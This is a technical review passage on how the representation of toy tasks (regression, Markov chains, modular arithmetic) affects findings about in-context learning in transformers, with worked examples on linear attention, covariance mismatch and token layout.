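# How the choice of representation in toy tasks shapes findings about in-context learning

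## The three toy tasks and the choices made in setting them up

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to adapt to a new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) use translation as an example in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* A large language model that receives the French words *maison* and *chat* with their English equivalents, followed by *chien*, can continue with *dog*. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) still describe the mechanisms behind this ability as largely unknown in *Learning without training*.

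The mechanisms behind in-context learning are hard to study in natural text because nobody can write down what a perfect predictor of English would answer. Researchers therefore train small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on toy tasks, which use artificial data generated by a rule the researchers know exactly. Most of this work uses linear regression, Markov chains or modular arithmetic.

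In this report, "representation" means everything about the form in which a task reaches the model: the coordinates and scale of the data, how sequences are split into tokens, what the symbols mean, and the family of rules each task comes from. Two groups can both study "in-context linear regression" and differ in all of these respects. When they do, it is unclear whether a finding applies to in-context learning in general or only to one way of setting it up.

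### In-context and in-weights learning

In-context learning is usually contrasted with in-weights learning, in which the model stores the answer or rule in its weights during training. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, devised a test for each. They trained transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters with labels, followed by a ninth character whose label the model had to supply. To test in-context learning, they used characters absent from training and randomly assigned them the labels 0 and 1 for each sequence, so that nothing stored in the weights could help. To test in-weights learning, they used characters from training with their original labels and excluded the ninth character from the first eight, so that the context could not help.

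Whether a model learns in context or in its weights depends on the data. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a simplified theory with two predictors, one that uses only the query and one that uses only the labels in the context. A gate chooses whichever has the lower expected error on a given input. It chooses the query predictor, which relies on memorization, where similar inputs recur often, and the context predictor where each input is too rare to memorize. In the 2022 experiments, in-context learning also grew stronger when a character's label could change between sequences but stayed the same within each one.

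### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, the units into which the researcher has cut the data. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and usually adds information about the token's position. Attention layers then update each vector by mixing in information from others. From the vector at position j an attention layer computes a query q_j, and from every vector i within reach it computes a key k_i and a value v_i, all by multiplication with learned matrices. The layer then adds to vector j (after one more learned matrix) the weighted sum

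Σ_i a_ij v_i, where a_ij = exp(k_i·q_j) / Σ_m exp(k_m·q_j).

The expression for a_ij is the softmax, which converts similarity scores into positive weights that sum to one. Linear attention omits this step and sets a_ij = k_i·q_j, which leaves only sums and products of the data. Theorists like it because they can compute its behaviour exactly. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) uses it to show that a single layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in its input. Gradient descent is the standard procedure for reducing an error by small corrections.

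Full transformers alternate attention with small feed-forward networks that process each position separately. They also contain layer normalization, which rescales each internal vector to a standard mean and spread. This removes most of the information about a vector's length, so it should matter when the inputs change scale, yet mathematical treatments often omit it. In *Attention with Markov*, for instance, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) leave it out because they judge its influence to be marginal in the settings they consider. A model's depth, or number of layers, limits how many look-ups it can chain together.

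### Linear regression

In the regression task every sequence has its own hidden weight vector w. The model receives pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, then a last input without its output, which it must supply. The rule is

y = w·x + ε,

where w·x is the inner product of the two vectors and ε is random noise, often zero.

Garg and colleagues set up the basic version with 20-coordinate inputs and no noise. They drew every x and every w independently from the standard Gaussian distribution N(0, I), so the inputs were isotropic, meaning they varied equally in all directions. They trained a GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters from scratch on squared error. Training ran for 500,000 steps, with 64 new sequences per step, each with a new w.

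The natural baseline is least squares, which chooses the w with the smallest total squared error on the examples, or the shortest such w if several tie. With 20 noiseless examples, it recovers w exactly. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Memorization cannot explain this accuracy, because even the best match among the 32 million weight vectors used in training would have left an error of about 0.2. If the outputs contain noise, the best predictor is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the size of w.

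### Markov chains

A Markov chain generates a sequence of symbols. In the simplest case, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one, and a transition table lists them, with P(i, j) giving the probability that j follows i. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) made this into an in-context task by drawing a new table for each sequence. They mostly used two or three symbols and drew each row of the table from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes all sets of row probabilities equally likely. Their main model had two attention layers and no feed-forward networks.

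A good predictor has to estimate the table from the sequence so far. Write c(i, j) for the number of times j has followed i, N(i) for the number of transitions out of i, and k for the number of symbols. The estimate is

P(i, j) ≈ (c(i, j) + 1) / (N(i) + k).

Suppose that the sequence so far is A B A A B A. The current symbol is A, and A has had three successors: B, A and B. The formula gives B a probability of (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. A cruder method, which only counts how often each symbol occurs, would favour A, since four of the six symbols are A. The two methods therefore leave different traces in a model's predictions, and Edelman and colleagues could follow a model in training as it moved from the crude count to the better one. (The formula ignores a little information in the first symbol, which they drew from the chain's long-run frequencies. The difference fades as the sequence grows.)

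*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) studies both regression and Markov chains. Least squares is the best possible use of noiseless examples under the Gaussian distribution over w, and the pair-counting rule is likewise the best possible under the Dirichlet distribution over tables. But the regression task presents input-output pairs and penalizes squared error, while the Markov chain task presents an unbroken stream of symbols and penalizes low probability on the next symbol.

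### Modular arithmetic

Arithmetic modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p, so that 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. The older version of the task has one rule for all the data, for example

c = a + b mod p.

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) used the modulus p = 97. It wrote each equation as five tokens (two numbers, the operation, an equals sign and the answer), trained on a random part of the 9,409 possible equations and tested on the rest. The modulus 113 is also common, as in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), which represents each number as a vector with a single 1 in that number's position.

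He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, turned modular arithmetic into an in-context task. Their rule is

z = ax + by mod p,

with a pair (a, b) that stays the same throughout a sequence and never appears in it. For p = 29 there are 841 such pairs. The model receives up to 32 triples x, y, z, each number as a token of its own, and training scores it only on the z's. Two triples can be enough to identify the rule. If (2, 1) gives 11 and (1, 4) gives 23, then 2a + b = 11 and a + 4b = 23, so a = 3 and b = 5, and the input (6, 2) must give 28.

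He and colleagues withheld some rules (a, b) from training and, separately, some inputs (x, y). This four-way split shows whether a model fails on new inputs, on new rules or only on the combination. Qchohi and Rossi (2026) reuse it in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*. Both teams call the tests with withheld rules out-of-distribution, meaning that the test data are drawn differently from the training data. Comparisons with the basic regression task need care, because an unseen w does not make a test out-of-distribution there. The training distribution already produces a new w for every sequence.

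### Studies with one fixed rule

Much of the literature on Markov chains and modular arithmetic is about in-weights learning. Makkuva and colleagues trained models on a single two-symbol chain with the same switching probabilities in every sequence. The best predictor for such data needs only the current symbol and the stored switching probabilities. In one experiment, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, their trained single-layer model worked this way, and attention to earlier symbols contributed only about one per cent of the size of the resulting vector.

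The same holds for addition modulo 97 or 113. A network that fills in the missing entries of the addition table has generalized to new inputs, but it stores the rule in its weights. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found networks that add numbers by rotation about a circle. This is a stored algorithm for one operation.

Some tasks require both stored knowledge and context. Edelman and colleagues describe an earlier task in which all sequences come from one chain, except that the symbol following each of certain trigger symbols stays the same within a sequence but can differ between sequences. A model needs stored statistics to predict most symbols and the context to predict those that follow a trigger. The task of He and colleagues also combines the two, though less obviously. The coefficients (a, b) change between sequences,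 but the token for 7 always means 7, so the model can store arithmetic in its weights and infer only the coefficients from context.

### One sequence in two layouts

A small regression problem illustrates the choice of representation. Let w = (2, −1). Then the input (1, 0) has the output 2, and the input (1, 1) has the output 1. The query is (3, 1), and its correct output is 5. The table gives two common ways to write this sequence.

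| Layout | Tokens |
|---|---|
| x and y in one token | (1, 0, 2), (1, 1, 1), (3, 1, 0) |
| x and y in separate tokens | (1, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1), (0, 1), (3, 1) |

In the upper row each token holds an input and its output, and the last 0 marks the place of the missing answer. In the lower row inputs and outputs alternate, and a 0 pads each output to the length of an input. Anyone who knows the conventions can convert one row into the other, but the lower row requires more work from the model. Only position shows that the token (0, 1) is an output and not an input. The model must also combine each x with its y before it can use the pair, which the upper row has already done. Garg and colleagues used separate tokens, as in the lower row. von Oswald and colleagues used joint tokens for most of their work, as did Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*.

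### The other choices

Numerical data need a basis, the set of directions or elementary functions used to express the data or the rules. In the basic regression task no basis is special, because rotating the axes doesn't change the distributions of x and w. Garg and colleagues also studied a variant in which w has only three non-zero coordinates. The original axes are special in that variant, because the rules are simple along them and complicated along most others. A basis can also be special if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The covariance, a matrix that records how much the inputs vary in each direction and how their coordinates vary together, then defines a special set of directions.

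Researchers also choose a basis when they inspect a trained network. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use a dense mixture of frequencies because earlier analysts had applied a transform suited to addition. The same embeddings are sparse under the transform suited to multiplication.

The studies scale their inputs differently, with little comment. Garg and colleagues use inputs with an average squared length of 20. Von Oswald and colleagues draw ten coordinates uniformly between −1 and 1, which gives an average of about 3.3. Letey divides the variance by the dimension, which gives an average of 1. All three draw w from a standard Gaussian, so the average squared output, ignoring noise, differs in the same proportions.

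Symbols raise a different problem because a number can enter the model as a vector coordinate, a string of digits or an arbitrary token. Power and colleagues chose arbitrary tokens, so the network had to learn every property of a number from the equations it appeared in. Symbols can also keep the same meaning in every sequence or change meaning from one sequence to the next, as the labels did in the experiments with handwritten characters.

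The remaining choice is the function class, which is the family of rules that each sequence's rule comes from, and the prior, which is the probability distribution over that family. Garg and colleagues tried decision trees and small neural networks in place of linear functions. The prior can be narrow even when the class is wide. Letey, for example, draws a limited number of weight vectors once and reuses them throughout training. Task diversity is the number or variety of distinct rules seen in training.

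### Lossless recoding and change of task

Some of these choices alter only how the data look, and others alter the problem. A lossless recoding is a reversible change in how the same data are written. The two layouts above are an example, and so is a scheme from Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten (2026), in *Effective Context in Transformers*, which replaces the symbols a, b, c and d by 00, 01, 10 and 11. If s is the sequence so far and φ(s) its recoded form, then

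P(next | φ(s)) = P(next | s),

because φ(s) determines s and the reverse. An ideal predictor with access to the whole sequence does equally well in either form. If a trained transformer does not, the cause must lie in its architecture, its training or the amount of the sequence within its reach. The last of these matters in practice: Fesharaki and colleagues prove that for a predictor limited to a fixed number of recent tokens, a lossless recoding can raise the lowest achievable loss.

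Changing the task changes the distribution of the data or of the rules, which may change the best answer. For the sequence A B A A B A, the best estimate for B was 0.6. If the tables instead come from a Dirichlet distribution concentrated around even odds, with 10 in place of each 1 in the formula, the best estimate is (2 + 10)/(3 + 20), or about 0.52. A model trained on such tables should answer differently, so a changed result is much less surprising than it would be after a recoding.

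It is not always obvious whether a change alters the task or only its representation. Multiplication modulo 5, with zero left out, is addition modulo 4 with the numbers relabelled. The powers 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ equal 1, 2, 4 and 3 modulo 5, and replacing each number with its exponent turns multiplication into addition. For example, 4 × 3 = 2 modulo 5 becomes 2 + 3 = 1 modulo 4. Power and colleagues point out that the same holds for every prime p if zero is left out. A network that receives arbitrary tokens therefore cannot distinguish multiplication modulo p from addition modulo p − 1.

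Rescaling the data can change the task if the outputs are noisy. Without noise, dividing all inputs and outputs by the same constant is a lossless recoding. With noise, if the researcher shrinks the inputs but not the noise, the examples become less informative.

Researchers also choose whether to train a new model on the recoded data or to recode only the test data for a model that is already trained. The second option is an out-of-distribution test, because the recoded inputs keep all the information but are of a kind the model was never trained on. Garg and colleagues ran tests of this type with rescaled and skewed inputs. Failure on such a test does not show that a model trained on the altered inputs would fail.

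### The phenomena at stake

The findings whose dependence on representation is in question are mostly of five kinds.

- Least-squares-like prediction: on regression tasks, a trained transformer's answers come close to those of the least-squares formula.
- Induction heads: an attention head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. In the Markov task, Edelman and colleagues found a statistical version that takes all earlier occurrences into account. It needs two layers, and their one-layer model never reached the right solution.
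- Sudden drops in loss: the error stays almost flat for a long stretch of training and then falls steeply, both in the regression experiments of Garg and colleagues (when they trained without a graded curriculum) and in the Markov task.
- Grokking: generalization arrives long after the model has fitted its training data. In one run on division modulo 97, Power and colleagues saw near-perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps and comparable accuracy on withheld equations only after almost a million.
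- Task-diversity thresholds: models begin to handle unseen rules once training includes enough distinct ones. He and colleagues put the number at about 256 of the 841 possible rules for a six-layer model, while in Letey's linear-attention model, given ample data and long contexts, it equals the dimension of the inputs.

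## Proofs for regression: the directions in which the data vary

On isotropic inputs, the transformer that Garg and colleagues trained predicted almost as well as least squares. This result doesn't establish what procedure the network uses, or whether it would use the same one if the inputs varied more in some directions than in others. For linear attention, theorists can answer both questions with proofs. The procedure is a form of gradient descent, and its details depend on whether the covariance of the inputs stays the same from one sequence to the next.

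### Step sizes stored in the weights

Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a layer of linear attention can carry out a step of gradient descent. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved that, for a single layer, the weights with the lowest training loss carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent uses the same step size in every direction, while preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix so that the step size can differ between directions.

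Suppose that w comes from a standard Gaussian distribution, that the inputs have variance λ_i along direction i, and that each sequence contains n examples. The best step size along direction i is then

1 / [(1 + 1/n) λ_i + (λ_1 + … + λ_d)/n].

For long sequences this is close to 1/λ_i, so the matrix is close to the inverse of the covariance. For example, if the variances are 4 and 1, the best steps are close to 1/4 and 1. With only 20 examples, the best steps are smaller, about 0.22 and 0.77, because a short sequence gives a less reliable gradient.

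These step sizes are part of the trained weights, so they are the same for every sequence. The model therefore infers w in context, but it learned the covariance during training.

Ahn and colleagues also considered isotropic inputs recorded in arbitrary, distorted coordinates. This recoding is lossless if w changes to match, so that every output stays the same. They trained three-layer linear transformers on such data, with five-coordinate inputs and 20 examples per sequence. The variances ranged from 0.0625 to 1 along randomly chosen directions, which stayed fixed throughout a training run. The loss fell almost to zero, and the matrices in all three layers approached the inverse covariance, up to a constant factor, so the trained weights in effect corrected for the distortion.

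### A model of any depth

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, solved a linear-attention model with any number of layers L and compared three designs for its data. In the first, inputs and rules are isotropic. In the second, the inputs have unequal variances along fixed directions. The third keeps the unequal variances but rotates the directions at random for each sequence.

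To make the model solvable, they assume that it keeps inputs and outputs in separate parts of its internal vectors and that all layers share the same weights. The key, query and value matrices then act only through a single d × d matrix, Γ. Two summaries of the examples also enter the formula:

Ĉ = (1/n) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ and b = (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i.

Ĉ is the covariance as measured in this one sequence, and b records how the outputs vary with the inputs. The prediction for a query x is

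f(x) = (1/L) xᵀ Γ (I + M + M² + … + M^(L−1)) b, where M = I − ĈΓ/L.

The formula looks opaque, but it describes L steps of gradient descent. The usual squared error on the examples, (1/2n) Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i)², has the gradient Ĉw − b. Start from w_0 = 0 and repeat

w_(ℓ+1) = w_ℓ − (1/L) Γ (Ĉw_ℓ − b).

The first step gives Γb/L, and each later step adds one more term of the sum in the formula. After L steps, x·w_L equals f(x) exactly. Inside the network, each example's token starts with its output y_i, and every layer subtracts a correction, so the token holds the remaining error. The query's token starts at zero and accumulates the prediction.

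Without noise, b equals Ĉw, and every step multiplies the remaining error in the estimate of w by the same matrix:

w − w_L = (I − ΓĈ/L)^L w.

A good Γ makes this matrix small, and the three designs differ in how far a single Γ can do so.

With isotropic inputs, training from Γ = 0 leads to Γ = γI, which means one step size for all directions. In a long sequence Ĉ is close to the identity matrix, so γ = L removes the whole error. One layer is then as good as a hundred. In a short sequence the measured covariance is uneven by chance, and extra layers help. With as many examples as dimensions, the loss formula gives 1/2 for one layer, 3/8 for two and 0 in the limit of unlimited depth, on a scale where always answering zero gives 1. (For n = αd examples the one-layer value is 1/(1 + α). The paper's text gives the square of this, which does not agree with its own loss formula.)

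### A fixed covariance

In the second design, every sequence has the same covariance C. For long sequences, Ĉ approaches C, and setting Γ = LC⁻¹ makes I − ΓĈ/L zero. A single layer again reaches zero loss, so adding layers doesn't help. The covariance of the rules does not appear in this solution, but it affects how fast training reaches it. For a one-layer model with isotropic rules, the equations imply that the model learns the right step size at a rate proportional to the cube of the variance, so it learns 64 times as fast with a variance of 4 as with a variance of 1.

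In a small example, the inputs have two coordinates with variances 4 and 1, so C = diag(4, 1). The sequences are long, there is no noise, and w is drawn from a standard Gaussian. The trained one-layer model has Γ = diag(1/4, 1), and its loss, summed over both directions, is zero.

Now test the same model on inputs with covariance diag(1, 4). Along the first direction, the step leaves a fraction 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 of the error. Along the second it leaves 1 − 4 = −3, which means that the step overshoots and the error ends up three times as large with the opposite sign. Squaring these factors and weighting them by the variances gives

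1 × (3/4)² + 4 × (−3)² = 36.6.

Always answering zero would give a loss of only 1 + 4 = 5. A two-layer model trained in the same way does even worse than the one-layer model, with a loss of about 324, because the second layer repeats the overshoot.

The test data in this example are the training data with the two coordinates swapped. Because the distribution of w is symmetric in the two coordinates, the swap is a lossless recoding, and a new model trained on the swapped data would also reach zero loss. The original model therefore fails because the data were recoded after training. Bordelon and colleagues illustrate the same brittleness by gradually rotating the test covariance away from the training covariance. The loss rises with the angle at every depth they plot.

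### A covariance rotated in each sequence

The third design puts the rotation into the training data. Each sequence has the same variances as the others, but along its own randomly chosen directions. No single matrix can be the inverse of all these covariances. The rotations also favour no direction on average, so training changes a Γ that starts at zero equally in every direction, and Γ remains a multiple of the identity. The trained model performs plain gradient descent with a single step size, γ/L.

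For variances of 4 and 1, the loss of a one-layer model is then

4(1 − 4γ)² + (1 − γ)² = 5 − 34γ + 65γ².

The loss is smallest at γ = 17/65 ≈ 0.26, where it is 0.55. This step is nearly right for the direction with variance 4 but much too short for the direction with variance 1, which accounts for almost all of the remaining loss. With two equal steps of size s, the loss is 4(1 − 4s)⁴ + (1 − s)⁴, which has a minimum of 0.24 at s ≈ 0.32. Each further layer adds a step and lowers the loss again, so depth helps even when the sequences are infinitely long.

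Without noise, least squares is the best predictor in all three designs, whatever the input distribution, so random rotation does not make the task harder for an ideal predictor. But it does prevent the network from using one shortcut, storing the inverse covariance in its weights. The network must instead adapt to each new covariance, which requires more layers in linear attention.

Bordelon and colleagues work out this cost for data whose variances fall off as a power law, with the k-th largest proportional to k^(−ν). They let the model see only N features of each input, a stand-in for the width of a network, and find a loss of roughly

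c_t t^(−β/(2+β)) + c_N N^(−νβ) + c_L L^(−β) + c_P P^(−νβ),

where t is training time, P is the number of examples per sequence, and β measures how strongly the rules concentrate on the high-variance directions. Too little width or too little depth can each hold the model back however large the other is. For a given amount of computation the best depth grows as N^ν, so the ideal shape of the network depends on the covariance of the data. That is a strong conclusion, and it rests on the third design: under a fixed covariance and long sequences, the depth term would vanish.

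### Layers with different weights

The losses of 0.55 and 0.24 assume that all steps have the same size. Two layers with different weights could take a step of 1/4 and then a step of 1. The first step removes the error along the direction with variance 4, and the second removes it along the other direction. The loss is then zero, however the covariance is rotated.

Bordelon and colleagues show that training does not find this solution if all layers start from the same value, because the layers then stay equal. In the two-direction example, making the two steps slightly unequal lowers the loss, so training that starts from unequal values would probably move away from equal steps.

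A model with zero training loss can still fail on other covariances, however. In *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) studied models that must handle every covariance whose variances lie within a given range. They proved that some models with separate weights per layer reach the lowest possible training loss but fail badly after a small shift in the distribution of covariances, with a bound on the error that grows ninefold with each layer. Models that reuse the same weights in every layer are less prone to this failure, provided that the training data include enough large variances in every direction. The table applies this to the example, and its last column gives the models' results on an even covariance with the same total variance, which was not in any model's training data.

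| Model | Variances 4 and 1 | Variances 1 and 4 | Variances 2.5 and 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers zero | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One layer, trained on 4 and 1 only | 0 | 36.6 | 6.0 |
| One layer, trained under rotation | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Two equal steps, trained under rotation | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.009 |
| Two unequal steps (1/4 and 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

The model with unequal steps has the lowest loss on the variances it was built for, but the model with equal steps does far better on variances between those values.

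Gatmiry and colleagues also ask how many layers such a range of covariances requires. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance. If the layers update only the outputs and leave the inputs unchanged, as in the model of Bordelon and colleagues, the number of layers must grow at least as fast as √κ, and well-chosen unequal steps achieve this rate. If the layers can also transform the inputs, depth is still needed, but log κ layers are enough.

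The argument does not depend on direction. In their experiments every covariance was isotropic and only its overall scale changed between sequences, yet models still needed more layers as the range of scales widened. One of their lemmas, which concerns scale alone, shows that for any fixed weights in the restricted kind of model, multiplying the example inputs and outputs by some factor between 1 and 36L² leaves the prediction off by at least a quarter of the correct answer, although the rule has not changed.

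### One drop in the loss or several

The covariance also affects the course of training. In linear attention the key and query matrices matter only through their product, so theorists often train the product as a single matrix. Real transformers keep them separate. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, compared the two versions on regression data with a fixed covariance and isotropic rules. With enough attention heads, both versions can represent the same predictors and both converge to approximate least squares, but they follow different paths during training.

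With merged weights, the prediction of a one-layer model is a sum over heads h,

Σ_h v_h bᵀU_h x,

where v_h is a number and U_h a matrix. With separate weights in their simplest form, where each head has one key vector k_h and one query vector q_h, the prediction is

Σ_h v_h (b·k_h)(q_h·x).

Training usually starts from small weights. In a product of small weights, a change to any one of them has little effect, so the loss stays on a plateau until some of the weights have grown.

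Training the merged model can come to rest only where all weights are zero or at the optimum, so its loss shows one plateau followed by one abrupt drop. The separate model can also come to rest where its heads have fitted any subset of the d directions of the covariance, which gives 2^d combinations. Starting from small weights, training passes through d + 1 of them, adding one direction at a time in order of decreasing variance.

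The variance of each direction determines how much the loss drops when a head learns that direction and how long the learning takes. In long sequences, the drop for direction m equals its variance λ_m, and the learning time is proportional to 1/λ_m². For variances of 4 and 1, the loss would start at 5, fall to 1, and then fall to 0, and the second direction would take about 16 times as long to learn as the first. Zhang and colleagues simulated a case with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. All six random starts produced four drops, and the plateaus were where the theory predicted.

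During a plateau, the model performs principal component regression, which is least squares restricted to the directions of greatest variance. A researcher who stopped training at that point could identify this algorithm correctly and still be wrong about what the model eventually learns.

The number of drops thus depends on both the data and the parametrization (how the model's formula is divided into trainable weights). Bordelon and colleagues mostly train Γ directly, and in their equations the loss begins to fall at once, without any plateau. When they train the separate matrices instead, the loss falls as a different power of training time but depends on depth in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that if each head has R key-query pairs instead of one, long plateaus appear only after every R directions, because the pairs in a head share a value weight that has already grown. They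 also found that larger initial weights shorten the plateaus, and at the largest scale they tried, the loss decays smoothly.

The optimizer and the variety of rules also matter. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed the same task under a simplified version of Muon, a recent training method that equalizes the size of an update across directions. Ordinary gradient descent learns the heads one by one, but the simplified Muon learns them all together. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), training a GPT-2 model on more diverse regression tasks shortened its plateau.

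Theorists still merge the weights for convenience, as in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026). When data are plentiful, this may have little effect on the final solution. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) compares the merged and separate versions and finds nearly the same weight structure once the number of training sequences exceeds the square of the input dimension. With fewer sequences, the separate version ends with a lower error on new data. Merging is a bigger problem for studying sudden learning, because it removes most of the phenomenon.

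### When the rules vary unevenly

So far the inputs have had unequal variances and the rules have been isotropic. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) instead studied isotropic inputs with weight vectors w that vary more in some directions than in others, in a pattern that can differ between training and testing. They derived the error of a one-layer linear-attention model for sequences of limited length, with noise and a limited number of distinct training rules.

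The error contains a mismatch term, which is large when the test rules vary strongly in directions where the training rules varied little. A simplified version of this term divides each test variance by the training variance in the same direction and averages the results. With training variances of 4 and 1, testing on the same distribution gives (4/4 + 1/1)/2 = 1. Swapping the test variances gives (1/4 + 4/1)/2 = 2.125. Putting all the test variance into the first direction, so that the variances are 5 and 0, gives (5/4 + 0)/2 = 0.625, which is lower than for a perfect match. The full formula also shows that, for a given total variance and with enough training data, the model does best on test rules that lie entirely along the direction in which the training rules varied most.

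Counterintuitively, adding more distinct rules to the training data can raise the test error if the training and test distributions are badly aligned, and the test distribution is not always the best one to train on. When training includes few distinct rules, concentrating them in fewer directions than the test will use can lower the error, because the model then learns the most important directions well. This advantage shrinks as the number of rules grows.

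A mismatch in the rules does less harm than the mismatch in the inputs that produced a loss of 36.6. With the long, noiseless sequences of that example, the trained model depends only on the covariance of the inputs, so changing the distribution of w would leave its loss at zero. Letey and colleagues describe the case where the examples leave some doubt about the rule and the model has to rely on what was common in training.

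### From linear to softmax attention

All these proofs leave out the softmax, which real transformers use. The omission makes surprisingly little difference when attention averages over a very large number of tokens drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance S. Softmax attention gives each token z a weight proportional to exp(a·z), where a depends linearly on the query. Multiplying the Gaussian density by exp(a·z) yields, up to a constant factor, the same Gaussian with its centre moved to Sa. The weighted average of the tokens is therefore Sa, which is linear in the query. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett, 2026) gives this derivation but applies it to a task with one fixed rule.

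In the regression task with joint tokens, each token contains an input x and its output w·x, so the tokens within a sequence are Gaussian. Their covariance includes the vector Cw, which b approaches in a long sequence. Softmax attention thus gives the query access to the same information as linear attention does.

Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, used this limit to prove a theorem about training. They bound how much the layer's output and gradients differ between a finite sequence and an infinite one, and show that the bound holds throughout training. Earlier results on one-layer linear attention, including those for inputs with unequal variances, then carry over to softmax attention if the sequences are long enough. The required length depends on the scale of the data, because the guaranteed rate of convergence becomes slower as the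 inputs grow. The theorem covers only one layer, so it does not apply to the results about depth.

For softmax models, the evidence is experimental. Bordelon and colleagues trained them with Adam, a standard optimizer, and found that depth still improved in-context learning. This supports the direction of the effect more than the exact exponents. Zhang and colleagues repeated their four-dimensional simulations with the softmax restored. The merged version again showed one drop in loss and the separate version showed several, although the later phases looked more like slow declines than flat plateaus.

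Letey and colleagues ran the most quantitative test. They trained a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and feed-forward networks on 20-dimensional inputs, then varied the distribution of the test rules. Their mismatch term had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the resulting errors. The simplified version described above reached 0.96, so the experiment confirms that alignment matters but gives little reason to prefer the full formula.

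Softmax attention differs from linear attention in other ways. According to *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), the heads of trained one-layer softmax models fall into a positive and a negative group, and these models handle sequences longer than those in training much better than linear models do. The two kinds of attention agree most closely on long sequences of Gaussian inputs, which is also the setting for most of the proofs.

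## Proofs for sequences: how the data are cut into tokens

The proofs in the previous section assume that each token holds an input together with its output. Putting the two in separate tokens is closer to ordinary text, which also spreads related information over several tokens, but it changes how many layers a transformer needs. A similar choice arises with Markov chains, where a token can hold a whole symbol, part of one, or several.

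### Inputs and outputs in separate tokens

Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives the prediction

(η/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i·x)

for a query x. Linear attention can compute this sum when each token contains both x_i and y_i, because the key can then carry x_i and the value y_i. Von Oswald and colleagues built their one-layer gradient step in this way.

The small regression sequence from the first section shows why the layout matters. Its examples are (1, 0) with output 2 and (1, 1) with output 1, and the query is (3, 1). The two inputs have inner products 3 and 4 with the query, and weighting the outputs by these gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. With a step size of 1, the prediction is 10/2 = 5, which happens to be correct. If inputs and outputs are in separate tokens, the token for (1, 0) still has inner product 3 with the query, but it contains no output to multiply by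 3, and the token for the output 2 contains no input to compare with the query. A linear layer only multiplies the entries of a token with each other and with the query, so no weights can produce the product y_i x_i from separate tokens.

An extra layer can solve the problem by copying each pair into one token. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single attention head with positional encodings can do this, with or without a softmax. They trained a two-layer attention-only model on alternating input and output tokens. It matched one step of gradient descent rather than two, and took about ten times as long to train as a model with joint tokens. Just before its loss fell to the level of gradient descent, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive only to the next token, as expected if the layer was copying.

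Linear attention can represent the copying step, but von Oswald and colleagues could train a model to do it only with a softmax in the first layer. A two-layer model with separate tokens may do the same regression as a one-layer model with joint tokens, so comparing layer counts across the two formats can be misleading.

Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of In-Context Learning in Shallow Transformers with Unstructured Data*, later analysed in more detail the case where inputs and labels are in separate tokens. They proved that one softmax layer without positional encodings fails no matter how many examples it receives, at least for a restricted form of the key and query matrices. The layer produces nearly the same output for the rule w and its opposite −w, so its best prediction is roughly zero.

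A two-layer model can succeed even without positional encodings if it has a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the construction of Xing and colleagues, the first layer averages all the tokens the mask allows and adds the result to the current one. The second token then holds x₁/2 and 3y₁/2, while the fourth holds (x₁ + x₂)/4 and y₁/4 + 5y₂/4. Each output now shares a token with its own input, though also with other inputs. Because the inputs are independent with mean zero, the mismatched products tend to cancel in the second layer. Without the mask, every token would receive the same average, and nothing would connect a particular x with its y.

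The cancellation is slow. For D examples in d dimensions, the error is of order √(d/log D), so halving the squared error requires roughly squaring the number of examples. Positional encodings allow a more direct solution, in which each output's token attends mainly to itself and its own input. Positional encodings clearly improved the predictions in experiments with five-dimensional inputs and 30 examples.

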